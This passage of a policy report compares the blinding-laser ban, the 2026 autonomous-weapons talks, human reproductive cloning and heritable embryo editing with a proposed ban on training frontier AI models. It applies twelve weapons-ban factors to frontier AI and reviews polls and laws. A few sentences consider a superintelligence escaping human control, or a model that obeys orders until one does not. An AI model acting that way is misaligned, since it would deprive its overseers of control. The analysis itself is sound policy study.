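- Both would spread to repressive governments, criminals and armed groups.
- A specific treaty would end arguments about whether existing law already prohibits them.
- A narrow ban would leave useful technology alone. Lasers went on to guide weapons and correct eyesight after 1995, and the memo expects self-driving cars to be equally safe from a ban on autonomous weapons.

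The memo concedes that blinding lasers were one type of weapon and would not have transformed warfare, whereas autonomous weapons are a broad class that might transform it. It concludes that this makes a pre-emptive ban more urgent.

Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied that the memo did not address how those differences would affect states' willingness to give the weapons up. Her own historical study had identified eight characteristics of successful weapons bans, and a similar study by Sean Watts had found seven factors that make a weapon easier to regulate. She combined them into a list of twelve factors, many of which favored banning blinding lasers. The lasers' effects were predictable and limited, so states knew exactly what they were forgoing. The ban was also narrow, and dazzlers could often achieve the same military objective.

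For autonomous weapons, she found that only one factor, the engagement of civil society, favoured a ban. She judged the other eleven irrelevant, inconclusive or unfavourable, and compared the weapons to crossbows and submarines, which states had tried and failed to ban. But she thought states might regulate autonomous weapons even if they would not ban them, as they had with nuclear weapons, and she supported the memo's call for a formal group of experts.

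The two sides even disagreed about whether autonomous weapons existed. Crootof counted any system that can independently select and engage targets, and said armies already used some. By that definition, it was too late for a pre-emptive ban. Human Rights Watch counted only systems without meaningful human control, and said these were still years away, which left time for a pre-emptive ban.

Crootof has the stronger argument about feasibility. A weapon's potential to revolutionise war is a reason to want a ban, but it also gives armies a reason to refuse one. Yet none of her twelve factors measures how long a military advantage would last, which was the memo's best point about 1995. If a weapon is cheap and easy to copy, the country that builds it first may soon face enemies who have it too. The memo cites an open letter in which AI researchers predicted that autonomous weapons would become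 "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they would be cheap and easy to copy.

### The twelve factors applied to frontier AI

Neither Crootof nor Watts designed the factors for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time. The last two columns below are this report's own application of the factors to a ban on training models more capable than those now in use. "Favours" means that the factor makes such a ban more likely to succeed.

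| A ban is likelier to succeed if | Crootof on autonomous weapons | Frontier AI | Reason for the marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon is ineffective | Uniquely effective in some situations | Opposes | Armies and companies already find weaker models useful and expect more from stronger ones. |
| Other means can achieve a similar military objective | Few substitutes where people cannot survive or react fast enough | Unclear | Present models and human staff can do much of the work, but nobody knows what a stronger model would add. |
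| The weapon resembles others and its effects are well understood | Novel | Opposes | Developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so governments would not know what they were giving up. |
| States have regulated it, or similar weapons, before | No related regulation | Unclear | Some governments regulate how developers test and report on models, but such rules are a long way from a ceiling on capability. |
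| It is unlikely to disrupt society or the military | Significant potential for disruption | Opposes | Supporters and critics of restraint both expect large effects. |
| Armed forces have not yet integrated it | Already in use | Unclear | No army uses a model that does not exist, but armies that use present models will want their successors. |
| It causes needless injury or suffering | Need not do so | Unclear | A model is not itself a means of injury, so the factor barely applies. |
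| It is inherently indiscriminate | Can be used with discrimination | Unclear | People can direct present models at chosen tasks. A superintelligence outside human control could endanger everyone, but experts disagree about how likely that is. |
| It is notorious enough to provoke public concern and activism | Favours a ban | Favours | Campaign groups and well-known researchers already warn the public about the danger. |
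| States are committed to regulating it | Most states that develop it are uninterested or opposed | Opposes | The United States, home to many of the leading developers, resists binding rules even for autonomous weapons. |
| The ban is clear and narrow | Scope unclear | Unclear | A limit on training compute would supply a clear number, but the number would only roughly track danger. |
| Others can identify violations | Extremely difficult | Unclear | Large data centres are visible, but the computations inside them are not. |

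Public concern is again the only factor that clearly favours restraint. Four weigh against it and seven are unclear, mostly because nobody has built the models that the ban would forbid. The tally is weak evidence because the factors overlap, with effectiveness, substitutes and disruption all partly measuring how much an army would lose. Protocol IV is also presumably among the bans from which Crootof and Watts drew their factors, so its good fit with the list does not independently confirm it.

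Landmines were effective, cheap and already in service almost everywhere, yet more than 160 countries eventually gave them up under a separate 1997 treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, began to withdraw because they wanted the option of using mines against an invasion. A strong campaign can therefore overcome several unfavourable factors, but the countries that feel they most need a weapon may stay out or leave.

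Armies probably gave up blinding lasers mainly because they had other ways to do the same job. The equivalent question for AI is whether weaker models are a good enough substitute for stronger ones, and Aguirre disagrees with Barnett and colleagues about this. An army would also ask whether its weaker models could match a rival's stronger ones.

### The autonomous weapons talks in 2026

The diplomats whom Human Rights Watch addressed in 2015 set up the formal group of experts, but they are still talking and have not agreed on a ban. By August 2026 the ICRC was describing autonomous weapons as "already a reality" in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), so it was too late to ban them before anyone used them.

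In September 2026 the expert group agreed on elements of a possible set of rules. According to the Ukrainian news report *Росія не зняла заперечень* (РБК-Україна), American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending the text and had removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026).

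That month 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that five states voted against it: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China was among nine that abstained. But the Convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members could block a decision at its Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November.

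Russia began by objecting to the participation of observers, which prevented the conference from adopting an agenda. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding document. A majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account of the drafting from the side of those who want a treaty. By two o'clock on the last morning, the draft called for negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer said that it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

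The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate for the expert group to work through 2027 and 2028. The group is expected to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The procedural disputes also kept members from formally reviewing the existing protocols, including the one on blinding lasers. The conference president called the result a significant achievement. Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) quotes a diplomat from a country that wanted new law, who said it was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

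The Convention produced a ban in 1995 under the same consensus rule, so the rule alone cannot explain the failure. Relations between Washington and Moscow were much better then, and a laser that blinds is easier to define than autonomy. But the reported opposition follows military interest fairly closely. Farge reports that about 100 countries favour binding rules and that big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the Guardian, adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, which are all developing AI weapons, preferred a non-binding agreement.

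Ukraine and China fit this pattern less well. According to Antena 3, both said they supported or would accept a new protocol, although Ukraine depends on drones to fight Russia and China is a major military power. They may have expected Russia to block the protocol, which would have let them support it without giving anything up. But a state that gains from a weapon may also fear its enemy's use of it, as armies did with blinding lasers.

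### How large is the military advantage?

Israel and the United States have used AI-based targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, Antena 3 reports, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. These figures show that armies use AI on a large scale, but not how much worse they would have done without it. A system that proposes targets for officers to approve also does not count as an autonomous weapon. Activists cited in AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) say that armed drones that strike independently have appeared in some conflicts but are not yet widespread.

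A limit on frontier AI would also affect armies differently from a ban on autonomous weapons. A drone can recognise a tank with a small model that runs on its own chip, so a ban on training larger general models would not affect it. The military case against limiting frontier AI depends more on planning, intelligence analysis, cyber operations and weapons research. Governments know less about the value of future models in these fields than about the value of drones, but a government that fears a rival may still assume it is high.

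Advocates of restraint can reply that a technology its owner cannot control may be less useful to an army than it appears. A commander needs to know roughly what a weapon will do. The ICRC warns that users of autonomous weapons probably will not know what or whom the weapon will strike, or when and where. Such a weapon could hit friendly troops or start a fight that nobody ordered. American officers had a similar worry about biological weapons. The problem would be worse with a superintelligence, since a government could use it to defeat a rival only if the system followed orders.

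Control is a matter of degree, though, and armies have tolerated quite unreliable weapons. Landmines cannot tell soldiers from children, but armies kept laying them because they slowed the enemy down. Engineers may also make AI more predictable, which would remove the objection and increase AI's military value. This reply is weakest if successive models obey orders and give their owner an advantage until one does not. Fear of losing control would then deter a government only from building that last model, and only if the government could recognise it in advance.

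The Geneva talks offer some evidence about whether governments accept the reply. The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, and an army that considered them useless would lose little by agreeing. Russia rejected even a general reference to prohibitions. It may have worried that a ban on unpredictable weapons would spread to weapons it trusts, so its refusal does not prove that it wants uncontrollable ones. But the warning about control has come mainly from the ICRC and campaigners, and generals would probably take it more seriously from an army that had tested such a system and rejected it.

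## Human reproductive cloning: strong aversion and little demand

Human reproductive cloning would produce a child with almost exactly the same genes as another person, living or dead. As far as anyone knows, it has never happened, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and companies now clone dogs and horses for customers. Barnett and colleagues accept human cloning as an apparent counterexample to their view. Critics of the comparison reply that most people found the idea of cloned babies repugnant, whereas hundreds of millions choose to use AI.

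### How cloning works

To clone a mammal, a technician removes the chromosomes from an unfertilised egg and fuses the egg with a body cell from that mammal. An electric pulse or a chemical then makes the egg start dividing as a fertilised egg would. Dolly the sheep came from a mammary gland cell, which is why her makers named her after the singer Dolly Parton, according to *Using a moot to develop students’ understanding of human cloning*. *Lessons Learned from Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* describes the technique's main purpose as research or "therapeutic" cloning, which aims to grow cells and tissues that a patient's immune system will accept.

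Research cloning and reproductive cloning follow the same steps for the first few days. A researcher then takes cells from the embryo, while someone who wanted a baby would have to transfer it to a womb. That transfer is an unusually clear place to draw a legal line, because nobody could do it by accident and lawmakers can forbid it without settling any other argument about embryo research. If someone claimed to have produced a clone, comparing the child's DNA with that of the supposed original would show whether the claim was true.

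### How dangerous it would be

Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 fused eggs, 29 of which became embryos that the team transferred to ewes. Novak, Brand and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning* that the success rate was therefore 0.36 per cent of fused eggs, or 3.4 per cent of transferred embryos.

Monkeys are a better guide to the risks for people. In 2018, Chinese scientists reported the first two monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. Axios' *Remember Dolly?* (2018) gives the figures for this successful attempt, which used cells from a foetus. Two clones made from adult cells died within hours, according to GeekWire. Liu, Cai and colleagues then cloned a monkey whose genes they had altered (*Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer*, 2019). Liao, Zhang and colleagues later tried cloning rhesus monkeys, first with the standard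 method and then with a new one (*Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, 2024).

| Attempt | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed macaques, foetal cells (2018) | 79 | 21 | Two births, both survived |
| Long-tailed macaques, adult cells (2018) | 181 | 42 | Two births, both died within hours |
| Long-tailed macaques, gene-edited donor (2019) | 325 | 65 | Five births |
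| Rhesus monkeys, standard method (2024) | 484 | 96 | One birth, died within 23 hours |
| Rhesus monkeys, new method (2024) | 11 | 7 | One birth, alive after two years |

Even in the better results with the standard method of cloning monkeys, each birth took between 10 and 13 surrogates, and most of the pregnancies failed. In a human experiment, those surrogates would be women. Copying an existing adult would also require adult cells, which in 2018 produced only baby monkeys that died. Liao and colleagues traced many of the losses to abnormal placentas, so their new method took the cells that form the placenta from an ordinary fertilised embryo. It produced one healthy monkey, which is too few to give a reliable success rate, and in people it would use up a fertilised embryo for every cloned one.

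These numbers are enough to explain why no respectable fertility clinic has tried, but not why the numbers for people are still unknown. Novak and colleagues, who want more cloning of endangered species and so have reason to be optimistic, report that experiments raised the success rate from between 1 and 3 per cent to 23.5 per cent in mice, and from 7 to 23.6 per cent in cattle. They make a fair point that success comes with repeated attempts, and nobody has made those attempts in people. A team had cloned human embryos from adult cells by 2014, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Broken barrier* (2018), but it did not start any pregnancies. The medical danger therefore discourages attempts to clone people, but it also persists partly because of the lack of attempts.

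### What the law forbids

Some bans are older than Dolly. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 made it a crime to create a human embryo with the same genes as another embryo, foetus or person. Britain's law of the same year referred to embryos in terms of fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. In November 2001 the High Court accepted an anti-abortion group's argument that the law therefore did not cover cloned embryos. Within three weeks Parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. Higher courts later reversed the High Court's ruling.

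The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with far more members than the European Union, opened a protocol against human cloning for signature in January 1998. The protocol prohibits any intervention that seeks to create a human being genetically identical to another. It has been in force since 2001 but binds only the countries that ratify it. Britain and Germany have not ratified it and rely on their own laws.

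A worldwide treaty against cloning babies failed even though nearly every government opposed the practice. France and Germany proposed one at the United Nations in 2001, but the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted it to ban research cloning too. In November 2003 Iran, acting for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the debate for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79 with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*.

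Delegates settled for a declaration, which the General Assembly adopted in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It called on states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. According to a United Nations account, Britain, China, India and Belgium voted against it but restated their opposition to reproductive cloning. They feared that the wording covered research. Britain called the text weak and non-binding, and Singapore's delegate complained that others had "hijacked" an effort on which everyone had agreed. The negotiators of the blinding laser ban avoided this problem by exempting rangefinders and the other lasers that armies wanted to keep.

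The same dispute stopped federal legislation. The House of Representatives passed bans on all human cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither, and the United States still has no federal law against cloning a baby. Some states have bans, President Clinton cut off federal funding in 1997, and the Food and Drug Administration says that anyone who wants to try needs its permission. These obstacles are real but much weaker than a nationwide criminal ban, so something other than the law probably explains much of the absence of cloned children in the United States.

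### Aversion, danger or lack of customers

Moral aversion is the usual explanation. In regular Gallup polls since 2001, roughly eight or nine in ten Americans have called cloning humans morally wrong. Opponents argue that a cloned child would grow up being compared to the original, or that parents would be ordering a product instead of accepting a child. Many of the laws have no expiry date and make no exception for a safe technique, so legislators evidently objected to more than the medical risk. By contrast, an American bioethics commission based its 1997 call for a ban mainly on safety and wanted Congress to reconsider after a few years.

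The third explanation is that few people want a clone. Most infertile couples can use IVF or donated eggs and sperm. Bereaved parents might hope to get a child back, but the clone would live a different life and have none of the first child's memories. A dictator who wanted a copy of himself would have to wait decades for it to grow up. No army or large company has ever had a strong reason to pay for the research.

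A few people have been willing to attempt human cloning. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religion whose followers believe extraterrestrials created life on Earth, announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve. It never produced a DNA test confirming this. Public disgust and the danger of cloning didn't deter Clonaid from making the claim, but it apparently lacked the ability to clone a human. A large market would probably have attracted more competent people.

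All three causes favoured restraint, so this case cannot show that any one of them alone would have been enough. Aversion may have mattered so much because there was so little demand for cloning.

### Animals that people do pay to clone

Animal cloning attracted commercial interest because it had customers. Cattle breeders in North America had used an older method that copied embryos, but they lost interest because nobody could tell what kind of animal an embryo would become. *40 years of AETE*, a history of European reproductive biotechnology, explains that Dolly revived the industry's interest because breeders could now copy an adult whose qualities they knew.

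Novak and colleagues report that companies in the United States, Argentina, China, South Korea and elsewhere now clone cattle, rodeo bulls, polo horses, drug-detecting dogs and pets. Laboratories and companies have produced hundreds or thousands of clones of most of these domestic species. Pet owners pay tens of thousands of dollars for a clone. In 2016 the Argentine player Adolfo Cambiaso rode six clones of one mare when he won his country's main polo championship. Polo players want the speed and temperament that made the original horse valuable, and much of that is genetic.

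Some customers have broken the law. Novak and colleagues' list includes the argali, a large wild sheep of central Asia, which someone cloned for an illegal trophy-hunting business. Cloning endangered animals for conservation has produced only 38 adult clones, and the scientists involved mostly blamed a lack of money.

Gallup has usually found that a majority of Americans consider animal cloning morally wrong too, though a smaller majority than for human cloning. The animal cloning industry grew anyway. The comparison with human cloning is imperfect, because a failed attempt harms a mare or a ewe instead of a woman, and regulators accept risks to animals that they would never accept for a child. Still, it suggests that majority disapproval alone may not stop a technology that buyers want.

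### Do people want AI?

Demand for AI is far greater than demand for human reproductive cloning. In October 2025 OpenAI said that more than 800 million people were using its chatbot ChatGPT every week. This is the company's own count of one product, but the comparison would hold even if the true figure were much lower. Companies and governments also want AI, and they can pay for its development whether or not the public likes it.

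People can use a product without approving of the technology, though. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of October 2026, 57 per cent of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42 per cent said it was good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). A Czech report on the poll, iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, gives a sample of more than 2,500 and describes a 33-year-old woman in Missouri who found AI very useful in a legal dispute over housing. But AI-generated videos had fooled her, and she did not want her two children to use AI in place of human contact.

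When pollsters ask what should happen next, the answer depends heavily on the options:

- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave American adults four options for what US companies should do. Thirty per cent chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 per cent chose to slow down.
- In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September, 48 per cent favoured a pause to reduce risks and 31 per cent wanted development to continue, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).
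- An AP-NORC poll asked about speed. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent said "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow".
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, found that people wanted to slow AI down but that very few wanted to stop it completely. Most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

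Two American polls asked specifically about superintelligence. The communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September and defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 per cent opposed companies building it and 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. A person could oppose companies building superintelligence and still want a government to build it, so the 58 per cent did not necessarily all favour a ban.

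The other poll, by the left-leaning firm Data for Progress, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68 per cent were in favour and 25 per cent against. The bill also had the support of 63 per cent of Republicans. Because the question combined a permanent ban with a temporary pause, the poll did not measure support for the ban alone.

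The critics are right that people want AI products, but the two polls suggest that most American voters would rather nobody built superintelligence for now. This opposition is weaker than the aversion to human cloning, and some of it may be shallow. Few respondents have had to choose between a ban and a promised cure for a disease, and the CBS poll found that most people expect AI to lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs.

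### Whether a taboo can be built

Advocates of restraint can reply that public attitudes change and that a taboo against superintelligence could still form. The history of cloning partly supports them. Aldous Huxley described mass-produced human copies in *Brave New World* in 1932. Scientists produced the first cloned frogs in 1957, and in the 1960s the geneticist Joshua Lederberg could still discuss human cloning as a possibility with real attractions. By the early 1970s the theologian Paul Ramsey and the bioethicist Leon Kass were arguing publicly against it. Clinton acted within two weeks of the news about Dolly in February 1997, and UNESCO condemned reproductive cloning that November. Governments moved so fast because the public had considered the idea, and mostly disliked it, for decades.

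People were averse to human reproductive cloning before the technology existed, partly because campaigners had argued against it. Those campaigners could draw on much older beliefs about parents, children and what makes a person unique. They also didn't have to persuade anyone to give up something they already had.

IVF is a less encouraging example for advocates of restraint. Kass and many religious leaders opposed it too, and some of their objections resembled those against cloning. Then Louise Brown was born healthy in 1978, large numbers of infertile couples sought treatment, and most of the public came to accept it. More than ten million children have since been born through IVF. Early aversion can therefore fade once a technology works and people want it. Aversion to human cloning has never been tested in this way, and researchers who edit embryos hope to offer parents something more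 useful than a clone.

People have told frightening stories about AI for at least as long. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", ends with robots exterminating nearly all of humanity. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed about the AP-NORC poll mentioned *The Terminator*, though he was more worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. Such stories did not keep people from adopting chatbots within a few years. Recent warnings about rogue AI agents have not changed every attitude either. In September 2026, 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share the Quinnipiac University Poll describes as little changed since March.

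Professions also enforce taboos, and cloning and AI differ more in this respect than in the polls. A fertility doctor who announced a plan to clone a baby would risk his licence and the respect of his colleagues, while an engineer who announces a plan to build superintelligence can raise money and recruit talented people. Some AI researchers have begun to condemn that goal in public, but several leading companies openly hold it.

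Superintelligence has no users yet, so people could reject it without giving up a product they already have. But companies are approaching it by improving products people like. Animal cloners also improved their technique for paying customers, and nobody is known to have used it to clone a person. However, everyone involved in putting a cloned embryo into a woman would recognise that as a separate step, whereas a developer might train a dangerous model in much the same way as the popular one before it.

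## Edited embryos: a prohibition under commercial pressure

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm and using it to start a pregnancy, so the child can pass the change on. Aguirre lists it among the technologies humanity chose to forgo. It is a harder test of restraint than cloning, because one scientist has already broken the prohibition and some parents badly want what the technique might offer. Several companies now hope to develop it.

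### Where the boundaries lie

Most gene editing alters a patient's body cells, and the patient's children don't inherit the change. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes how doctors in Philadelphia rewrote a single letter of DNA in the liver cells of a baby with a rare metabolic disease. Regulators can nearly always tell such a treatment from embryo editing. A drug injected into the blood might accidentally reach the eggs or sperm, but developers can test for that.

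Scientists also edit embryos purely for research. As with cloning, the dividing line is the transfer to a womb.

In embryo selection, a clinic tests several IVF embryos and transfers one without the harmful gene. This is technically distinct from editing because it changes no DNA. According to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), some companies already screen embryos for IQ and height, which makes the moral distinction less clear because it raises the same fear of designer babies. Selection is also the main substitute for editing. When one parent carries a single copy of a dominant disease gene, about half of the couple's embryos should be free of it. Only a few couples, such as two people with sickle cell disease, cannot produce a healthy embryo.

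Mitochondrial donation is the hardest to classify. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and have a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. A clinic can move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. Daughters pass on the donor's mitochondrial genes, so the change is heritable, although nobody has edited a gene. Britain legalised the procedure in 2015 but kept its ban on editing nuclear DNA. The paper *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* predicted that the British law would probably lead to permission for nuclear editing too. That has not happened, so lawmakers have been able to maintain a somewhat artificial distinction for more than ten years.

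### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He edited their embryos with CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts both strands of DNA at a chosen place. He targeted CCR5, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. Some people, mainly of European descent, inherit a version of the gene that lacks 32 letters, and those with two copies are highly resistant to the virus. He hoped to give the children similar resistance. The medical case was weak because clinics could already wash a father's sperm to avoid passing HIV to his child.

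In November 2018 He announced the birth of twin girls, known by the pseudonyms Lulu and Nana (Foong 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). A third child from the project was born the following year. His own data showed that neither twin had the natural 32-letter deletion. Both of Nana's copies of the gene had changes that probably disabled them. Lulu had one normal copy and one that lacked 15 letters, and nobody had tested whether either girl's changes gave protection. The editing also seemed to have affected some cells and missed others, a problem called mosaicism. Independent scientists have never published an examination of the children, so the extent of any harm is unknown.

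Several scientists knew about the work beforehand, but the professional norm against it did not lead them to report it. Michael Deem, He's former adviser at Rice University, told reporters that he had been in China when participants gave their consent. Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy months before the birth. Mello privately told He that he disapproved, but neither Mello nor the others who knew made the matter public.

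That norm already existed. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* reviewed statements that ethics bodies and scientific groups had issued by early 2018, and found that most expressly opposed heritable editing at that time. After He's announcement, the organisers of the summit where he presented his work called clinical trials too risky. But they also said it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards such trials, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. Other prominent scientists called for a moratorium in the journal Nature. The profession agreed that He had acted wrongly, but not that heritable editing should be prohibited forever.

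Chinese officials halted He's work within days. Investigators found that he had forged an ethics certificate and arranged for others to take blood tests in place of the HIV-positive men, whom Chinese rules barred from fertility treatment. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two collaborators received lighter sentences.

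The court used a general medical offence because China had banned embryo editing for reproduction only through guidelines, which *Legal reflections* describes as less enforceable than laws. In 2021 China made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

### How many countries forbid it

The main policy survey, published in October 2020, covered 106 countries. Seventy prohibited heritable editing outright and five prohibited it with possible exceptions, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*. The rest had unclear policies or none, and no country explicitly permitted it. Rules on laboratory editing were much looser. Eleven countries explicitly permitted it, 23 prohibited it in whole or in part, and 56 had no policy.

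Two of the survey's authors worked for the Center, which campaigns against heritable editing and argues that a global agreement could be within reach. The count is careful, but it measures only the content of policies. *Response to Levrier* (Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn, 2021), a reply to a critic, explains that the survey was not an attempt to predict how courts or legislatures might act. China already had a prohibition when He Jiankui began his experiment, so a long list of prohibitions is weak evidence that anyone enforces them.

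The United States uses an unusual budget rule to block trials involving heritably modified embryos. Normally, a company that wants to test a new biological product on people applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency objects. Section 734 of the fiscal 2026 text from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2025) forbids the FDA to spend money acknowledging an application that involves such an embryo. It deems any such application "to have not been received", so the 30 days never begin and nobody can lawfully start a trial. The rule also blocks mitochondrial donation, which Britain allows, but privately funded laboratory work can continue.

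Congress has to renew this rider with each year's budget, and it has been in the spending bill since fiscal 2016. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reported that a House committee restored it by voice vote in 2019 after an earlier draft had left it out. The House bill for fiscal 2027 repeats it word for word. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill passed on 4 June 2026. The rider has lasted a decade even though opponents could have removed it in any year, but until recently hardly anyone had money at stake in removing it.

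Elsewhere the rules have changed little. South Africa's 2024 research ethics guidelines appeared to treat heritable editing as a possibility, though the country's health law still seemed to forbid it. The World Health Organization published a voluntary governance framework in 2021 and planned to review it within three years. No review had appeared by the end of 2025, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*.

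### The moratorium call and the companies

On 27 May 2025 three gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) explains that current techniques are not safe enough and that the world lacks the rules and ethical consensus to proceed. They also see no compelling medical need. The organisations want stronger laws, no academic or financial rewards for researchers who go ahead anyway, and limits on access to equipment and materials. The call has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out.

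The signatories have interests of their own. The Alliance's members include companies that develop gene therapies for patients, and a scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in their products. Cheap embryo editing might also compete with those products one day. These interests don't make the safety warnings wrong, and other scientists share the same concerns.

Investors were already funding embryo editing despite the prohibition. The best-funded company is Preventive, in San Francisco, whose founder, Lucas Harrington, trained in the laboratory of the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna. Fortune (2025) reports that Preventive has raised about $30 million and that its backers include Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's chief executive. The company says it will not start human trials until it has established safety. A Wall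 Street Journal reporter told KQED that executives had privately claimed to have found an interested couple with a genetic disease, which Harrington denied.

Cathy Tie co-founded a second company, Manhattan Genomics, which closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. She then started Origin Genomics, which tests gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos in a New York laboratory. Tie told NPR that she hopes to gather enough evidence to persuade Congress to drop the rider. Undark also names Bootstrap Bio among the startups that have considered using edited embryos in pregnancies.

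Undark reports that treating a patient's body cells routinely costs millions of dollars, while Harrington estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand. His figure is best treated as an optimistic lower bound, because he later founded a company on that idea and because IVF and years of safety studies would add to the price.

The technique has also improved. CRISPR-Cas9 could make large unintended changes in embryos and perhaps destroy a whole chromosome. In 2026, two studies on human embryos used base editing, which changes one DNA letter without cutting both strands. Amander Clark, a biologist not involved in the studies, had thought six years earlier that embryo editing was a "non-starter", but said the new work restored the possibility of using it as a treatment. Hunt (2026) quotes her in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* but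 adds that scientists still see significant obstacles. According to a Chemical & Engineering News headline listed by ISCT, one of the three organisations behind the moratorium call, base editing "fixes some mutations and creates others".

Demand is harder to judge than cost. Tie says that hundreds of millions of people have the inherited diseases she wants to prevent, but most couples at risk could use embryo selection instead. Nicole and Asaf Ezra, who donated embryos to Origin and invested in it, show why some couples still want editing. Nicole has an inherited condition that causes bowel cancer. Several rounds of IVF gave the couple one healthy embryo, and the pregnancy ended in a miscarriage. Editing could give such couples more embryos to use. The market would be far larger if parents could also buy enhancements. The gene-editing researcher Fyodor Urnov told NPR that he thinks this is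 the companies' real goal, though Tie denies it.

### Two explanations for the lack of a second case

Nobody is known to have produced another edited baby since He's project. One explanation is that the prohibition works: China punished the person who broke it, other governments kept their bans, and scientists took notice. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he is not known to have gone further. The American companies also say they will wait for evidence of safety, and Tie is trying to change the law instead of ignoring it.

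The other explanation for why the prohibition held is that almost nobody had a good reason to break it. He Jiankui took a large risk to give children a benefit they hardly needed, with a tool that could damage their chromosomes. A clinic that copied him would have had trouble finding customers even without the threat of prison. On this view, the prohibition is weakening now that the technique is improving and investors expect a market. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who has worked on embryo editing for six years, told Undark that there had been no sign of anyone pushing it towards clinics until "suddenly, in 2025, there are more than one".

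The professional taboo on announcing the goal of making edited babies has weakened, and a scientist who states that goal can now raise $30 million. Investment alone doesn't prove that the prohibition itself is weakening. American law allows the laboratory work these companies have described, and none of them is known to have started a pregnancy.

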